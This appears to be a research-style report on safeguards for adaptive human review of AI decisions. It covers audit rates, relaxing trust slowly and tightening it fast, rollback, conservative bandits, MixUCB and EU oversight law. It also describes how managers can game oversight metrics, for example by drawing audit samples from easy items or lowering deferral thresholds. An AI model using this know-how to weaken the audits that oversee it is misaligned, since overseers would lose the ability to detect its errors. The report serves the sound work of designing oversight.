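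Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet (2025), in *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting*, consider options that can hide successes but not invent them. Their method gradually eliminates options that report poor results and pays bonuses at the end, which makes full reporting the best strategy. Regret grows logarithmically, an improvement on the earlier rate of *T* to the power 2/3. They also cite work from 2020 in which options aim only to be chosen as often as possible. Ordinary bandit algorithms work well in that case because holding back effort brings no benefit. An organisation that pays reviewers by volume is in a worse position, because careful work takes reviewers more time.

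### Managers judged by a metric

Managers can improve a performance figure without anyone recording a false verdict. The AI that is 97% accurate on 700 easy items and 65% accurate on 300 hard ones has a true average of 87.4%. If a manager draws 90% of the audit sample from the easy items and doesn't reweight the result, the reported average rises to 93.8%. A manager judged by the share of work that the AI handles can raise that share by lowering the deferral threshold. A manager judged by waiting times can let the AI decide whenever a queue forms. Simulations by Saketos and colleagues showed that this can keep queues short while accuracy falls.

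The clearest evidence that people manipulate such figures comes from schools. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for suspicious answer patterns in Chicago test results. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of elementary school classrooms each year, and found that fairly small changes in incentives had a large effect on cheating. The rate in review operations could be quite different, but managers there, like those teachers, often control both the work and its measurement.

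Gaming is hard to prove because measurements can also change for legitimate reasons. Meta attributed a rise in reported nudity on Instagram to better training for its labellers. That rise made the company look worse, but an equal fall would look like success, and outsiders could not tell whether the content or the measurement had changed unless the organisation had labelled the same sample by both methods.

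## Which safeguards limit the harm an adaptive policy can do?

An adaptive policy can cut human review where people need it most if someone games its feedback or if it learns from tired reviewers' decisions or outdated results. Safeguards are limits that the policy cannot change, however good its results look.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum rate of random audits | Review stops, so errors stay hidden | Reviews of items that the AI mostly gets right |
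| Mandatory human review | Some errors are too rare and severe to learn from | Reviewers' time and delays |
| Slow relaxation and fast tightening | Misplaced trust lasts longer than misplaced caution | False alarms |
| Limit on each change | One batch of bad data hands a whole category to the AI | Delay in using a good AI |
| Replay on past data | A new policy has a fault | Storing old items and verdicts |
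| Rollback to a fixed policy | The live policy fails in an unforeseen way | Keeping enough reviewers |

### A minimum audit rate

An organisation might require people to audit at least 1% of the items that the AI decides in every category. It would select these items at random after the AI has decided them. This minimum would apply even when the AI has a good record or the review queue is long. The audits also give every item a known chance of review, which is necessary for inverse-probability weighting.

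Suppose the AI in the running example handles 10,000 items a day with 90% accuracy. Each of the 100 daily audits costs 1 more than leaving the item to the AI, so the audits add 100 a day to the 10,000 that the AI's errors cost. The best evidence for a minimum level of auditing is the customs replay in country T, where a small share of random inspections prevented the collapse in revenue.

A clean audit record only puts an upper bound on the error rate. By the rule of three, if people find no errors in *n* random audits, the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This is because an AI with error rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of passing *n* audits without an error, and that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Zero errors in 3,000 audits therefore supports only an error rate below 0.1%. At 100 audits a day, establishing that bound takes 30 days, or longer if people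 find any errors.

| Errors found | Audits needed to support a rate below 0.1% | Days at 100 audits a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 1 | 4,740 | 47 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63 |

This limit applies to the average over all items. If the organisation wants the same assurance for each of 50 equally common categories, each category gets two audits a day and needs 1,500 days to reach 3,000. The calculation also assumes that auditors notice every error. If they catch only 70%, 3,000 clean audits support an error rate below 0.14%.

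A model update restarts the audit count, because the new model may make different mistakes from the old one. If a vendor updates the model every two weeks, each version gets 1,400 audits, which can at best support a claim that its error rate is below 0.21%. The organisation can recover some evidence by running the new model on items that people have already checked, but those items may be out of date or may have been in the new model's training data. Reusing old items also works poorly for an AI agent, since a new agent may propose actions that the old one never did.

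### Mandatory review for severe cases

Suppose an AI makes one error in every 10,000 items, and each error costs 100,000. Its accuracy of 99.99% is far above the 80% threshold, yet its errors cost an average of 10 per item, five times the price of a review. Auditing 1% of items for 30 days would have a 74% chance of finding no errors. Over those 30 days, the AI would make about 30 errors, costing 3 million, while human review of all 300,000 items would cost 600,000.

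To justify leaving these items to the AI, the organisation would have to show that the error rate is below 1 in 50,000. This would take 150,000 audits with no errors found, or about four years at 100 a day. Learning from average error rates is too slow here, so the organisation has to decide which items people must review based on the possible consequences of an error.

An adaptive policy can often identify in advance the items where an error would be severe, such as commands that delete data or decisions that close an account. Suppose these items make up 1% of the stream but contain 90% of the severe errors. Reviewing them costs 200 a day and, if reviewers catch every error, saves an average of 90,000 a day. About 1 in 100,000 of the remaining items has a severe error, an average loss of 1 per item. Reviewing each one would cost 2, so the AI can handle them without review.

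The benefit of human review depends on how carefully reviewers check. If they caught as small a share as Anthropic's paid testers did, 86% of the severe errors sent to them would still go through. The system also has to hold irreversible actions until review is finished, which causes delay.

### Relaxing slowly and tightening fast

An organisation can detect unnecessary review of an AI's work much sooner than it can detect a drop in the AI's accuracy. If people review all 10,000 items a day, they need about 45 minutes to collect the 312 reviews that show the AI is 90% accurate. If they audit only 1%, they need about 11 hours to detect a fall from 90% to 70%. A false alarm therefore leads to about 312 unnecessary reviews, while late detection leaves about 4,500 items unreviewed. If an unnecessary review and a missed one count equally, returning to full review is worthwhile even when there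 is only about a one in 15 chance that the fall is real.

Recent failures should be enough to return tasks to human review, because an average of all results changes too slowly, as in the earned-trust example. But returning tasks quickly also requires spare reviewers. If people can handle only 1,000 items a day, the organisation may have to start with the affected category and hold back irreversible actions in it.

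Limiting how far the allocation can move per update slows relaxation further. Suppose corrupted data make an AI with 70% accuracy look ready to work alone. If the policy hands it the whole category at once, late detection again costs about 4,500. If the AI's share can rise by at most ten percentage points an hour, people still review about 375 randomly chosen items in the first hour. They would probably discover the mistake within that hour, at a cost of about 42.

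If the AI really is 90% accurate, the hourly limit adds about 1,900 to the cost of the handover. Ten daily steps would add 45,000, ten times as much as they could save in this example. Each step should therefore last only long enough for people to review a few hundred items, unless errors are severe or take longer to detect. The limit should apply only to reductions in human review, since limiting increases as well would slow the response to a failure.

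### Replay and rollback

An organisation can run a new policy on stored items before releasing it and compare its choices and costs with those of the current policy. Meta did this before the live test of its bandit.

Replay can reveal a programming error or a badly chosen setting, but it cannot check decisions on kinds of items that people never reviewed, because there is no right answer to compare with. It also cannot show how fraudsters would react to the new policy or how reviewers would perform under the queue it would create. A short replay can also undervalue exploration, because the benefits take time to appear.

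Rollback replaces a failing policy with a fixed one that the organisation has kept ready. Claude Code does this on a small scale when it returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. Someone must decide beforehand what triggers the switch. A log of past decisions lets people recheck the items that the failing policy handled.

The fixed policy is a usable fallback only if there are enough reviewers for the items it sends them. If it sends 3,000 items a day but the organisation has since cut capacity to 500, the backlog would grow by 2,500 a day. The fixed policy can also be out of date, like the fixed model in FraudFox's test, so the organisation should test it on recent items too.

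### Conservative bandits

A conservative bandit falls back on a default for individual choices instead of replacing the whole policy. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a company that wants to try new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any time. At every point, the total reward so far must be at least 1 − *α* times what the default would have earned, where *α* is the tolerated loss, here 10%.

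Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, repeats three steps:

1. It finds the option with the highest upper confidence bound.
2. It calculates the lowest plausible total reward if it takes that option, using lower confidence bounds for this choice and all earlier ones.
3. If that total still meets the limit, it takes the option. Otherwise it uses the default.

Each use of the default adds to a budget for exploration. If the default yields 0.5 per round and *α* is 10%, the algorithm must average at least 0.45 per round to meet the limit, so each default round adds 0.05 to the budget. An untested option might yield nothing, so the algorithm needs nine default rounds to allow for one trial of it.

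With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the limit holds at every point in time. For *K* alternatives and *n* rounds, the worst-case regret is of the order of √(*KnL*) + *KL*/(*αμ*₀), where *μ*₀ is the default's average reward and *L* is a logarithmic term. The second term is the regret added by keeping to the limit. Building the whole budget first is simpler but can multiply the first term by 1/(*αμ*₀), which is 20 in this example. Wu and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid the added term, apart from the logarithm. When an opponent chooses the rewards, their method still keeps to the limit, but the added term grows with the square of 1/(*αμ*₀).

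The simulations used a default worth 0.5, one alternative worth 0.6 and three worth 0.4. With a 10% tolerance, the algorithm's average regret eventually came close to that of an ordinary upper-confidence-bound algorithm. Another algorithm, which had to meet that limit only in the final round, had lower regret but broke the limit early on.

In the running example, the default could be human review of every item, at a cost of 2 per item, with a tolerance of 10%. The average cost must then stay below 2.2. An untested AI might be wrong every time, so the policy needs 39 human reviews for each item it lets the AI decide. After 180 correct verdicts in 200 reviews, the lower bound on the AI's accuracy is 77%, so its decisions cost at most 2.3 per item on average. The 200 reviews have kept the total cost 40 below the limit, which is enough to let the AI decide 400 items. The lower-bound policy described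 earlier would still send every item to a person.

The guarantee's value depends on how well the default performs. Wu and colleagues assume that the default's average performance stays the same, though one version of their method learns that average when it is unknown. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) notes that historical data can often supply an estimate. But if reviewers have become tired or lost skill since the data were collected, the estimate is too high, and staying within 10% of poor human review does little to limit harm.

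A large budget is also a risk. After 10,000 human reviews the budget is 2,000, so an AI that suddenly failed could give about 256 wrong verdicts in a row before the total broke the limit. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter limit on the expected reward in every round, which prevents a budget from building up. Single outcomes can still be bad under this limit, and *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that no learning algorithm can guarantee actual results that are never worse than the default's.

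### MixUCB

*MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that leaves the decision to a human expert when uncertainty is high. For each item, the method finds the action with the highest optimistic estimate of reward and subtracts that action's pessimistic estimate from its optimistic one. If the difference is at least a chosen threshold Δ, the expert chooses the action. For example, with Δ at 0.5, the expert decides when the estimates are 0.3 and 0.95, and the AI takes the action when they are 0.6 and 0.95.

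If the ranges contain the true rewards, the AI never takes an action more than Δ worse than the best one. The limit on the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of items, but halving Δ roughly quadruples it. This limit can be too loose to be useful. In one experiment with about 300 items, it is at least 1,200 questions.

Su and colleagues allow for imperfect experts, who choose better actions more often but sometimes pick a worse one. Their formula sets an upper limit on the average loss from these mistakes, but the limit is too low when the actions have similar values. With two actions worth 1 and 0.75 and a rationality parameter of 5, the expert loses an average of 0.056, above the formula's limit of 0.007. The limit on the AI's own mistakes does not depend on this formula.

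The experiments compared MixUCB with LinUCB, a standard algorithm that never consults an expert. On artificial data, MixUCB avoided LinUCB's very poor early actions. But two of its three versions earned less total reward than LinUCB, because they followed a simulated expert who often chose badly. The third version received the exact expected reward of every action and did better than LinUCB. The version that received only the expert's choice stopped consulting the expert after about 100 items, and the other two stopped within 30.

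MixUCB did better than LinUCB on data about robot feeding, heart disease and medical images, partly because LinUCB's reward model fitted these data badly. On the two medical data sets, the simulated experts always gave the right label, so the results show little about real doctors.

The method assumes that an expert is always available and equally reliable. Su and colleagues say that a fee for each question could be added to the theory, but their experiments did not include one. The AI also receives the reward for every action it takes without asking the expert, which is more feedback than most content moderation provides. Since the method stops asking the expert once its ranges are narrow, it needs a minimum audit rate to detect later changes.

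### Legal minimums in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, lets users complain about moderation decisions. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and platforms may not make them solely by automated means. In Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that a person need not examine every complaint. The act's explanatory text requires human review of complaint-handling "systems", which they read as supervision of the whole process. Their interpretation does not have the authority of a court ruling.

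According to the text published by the Council of the European Union, the act also requires online marketplaces to make reasonable efforts to check at random whether official databases list their products as illegal. It also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks every year and before introducing functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Neither requirement sets a minimum rate of human review.

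According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Apart from this rule, Article 14 does not set an audit rate or require a person to review every item.

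These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety law. The stand-alone group includes AI for employment, education and credit assessment, and the duties were previously due to apply to it from 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Systems already on the market by the new dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

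Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the act divides responsibility for this bias between AI providers and the organisations that use their systems. Awareness alone may not help much. An organisation could warn its reviewers about automation bias and still not know how many errors they miss, unless it tests them with seeded items or blind reviews.

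### Do fixed minimums waste reviewers?

The main objection to fixed minimums is that they take reviewers away from items where review would do more good. Suppose reviewers spend all their time on items where the AI is 60% accurate. Each review there prevents an average loss of 4, compared with 1 for an audit of items where the AI is 90% accurate. The 100 daily audits then increase losses from missed corrections by 300 a day, or 9,000 a month. An undetected fall to 70% accuracy increases losses by 10,000 a day compared with human review. The audits are therefore worthwhile if they shorten such a fall by about one day a month, provided the organisation can find reviewers once it detects the problem.

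The objection applies more strongly to human review of every complaint. Griffin and Stallman note that YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and that heavier workloads would probably lead moderators to approve automated decisions without really checking them. They propose that experts review representative samples instead, and that users who lose a whole account should generally be able to appeal to a person.

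York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a post for the digital rights group EFF, want human moderators to decide all appeals. They also call for regular bias audits, particularly in less widely supported languages and conflict zones. A sample can measure the error rate, but reviewing every appeal also helps users whose wrongly removed posts the sample would miss. If moderators only glance at each appeal, though, those users gain little. Carefully reviewing each serious case and sampling the rest seems a better use of limited time.

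The minimum amount of auditing also need not be a fixed percentage of items. Three thousand audits that find no errors support the same upper limit on the error rate whether they come from 300,000 items or a billion. Auditing 1% of YouTube's removed comments would have taken 11.6 million reviews, far more than measuring the error rate requires. But when the audited share is smaller, the system decides more items before anyone notices a change in accuracy. At 100 audits a day, a fall from 90% to 70% accuracy would take about 11 hours to detect, during which YouTube would have removed almost 6 million comments. A large platform should therefore set the number of audits by how many wrong decisions it can accept before it detects a failure.
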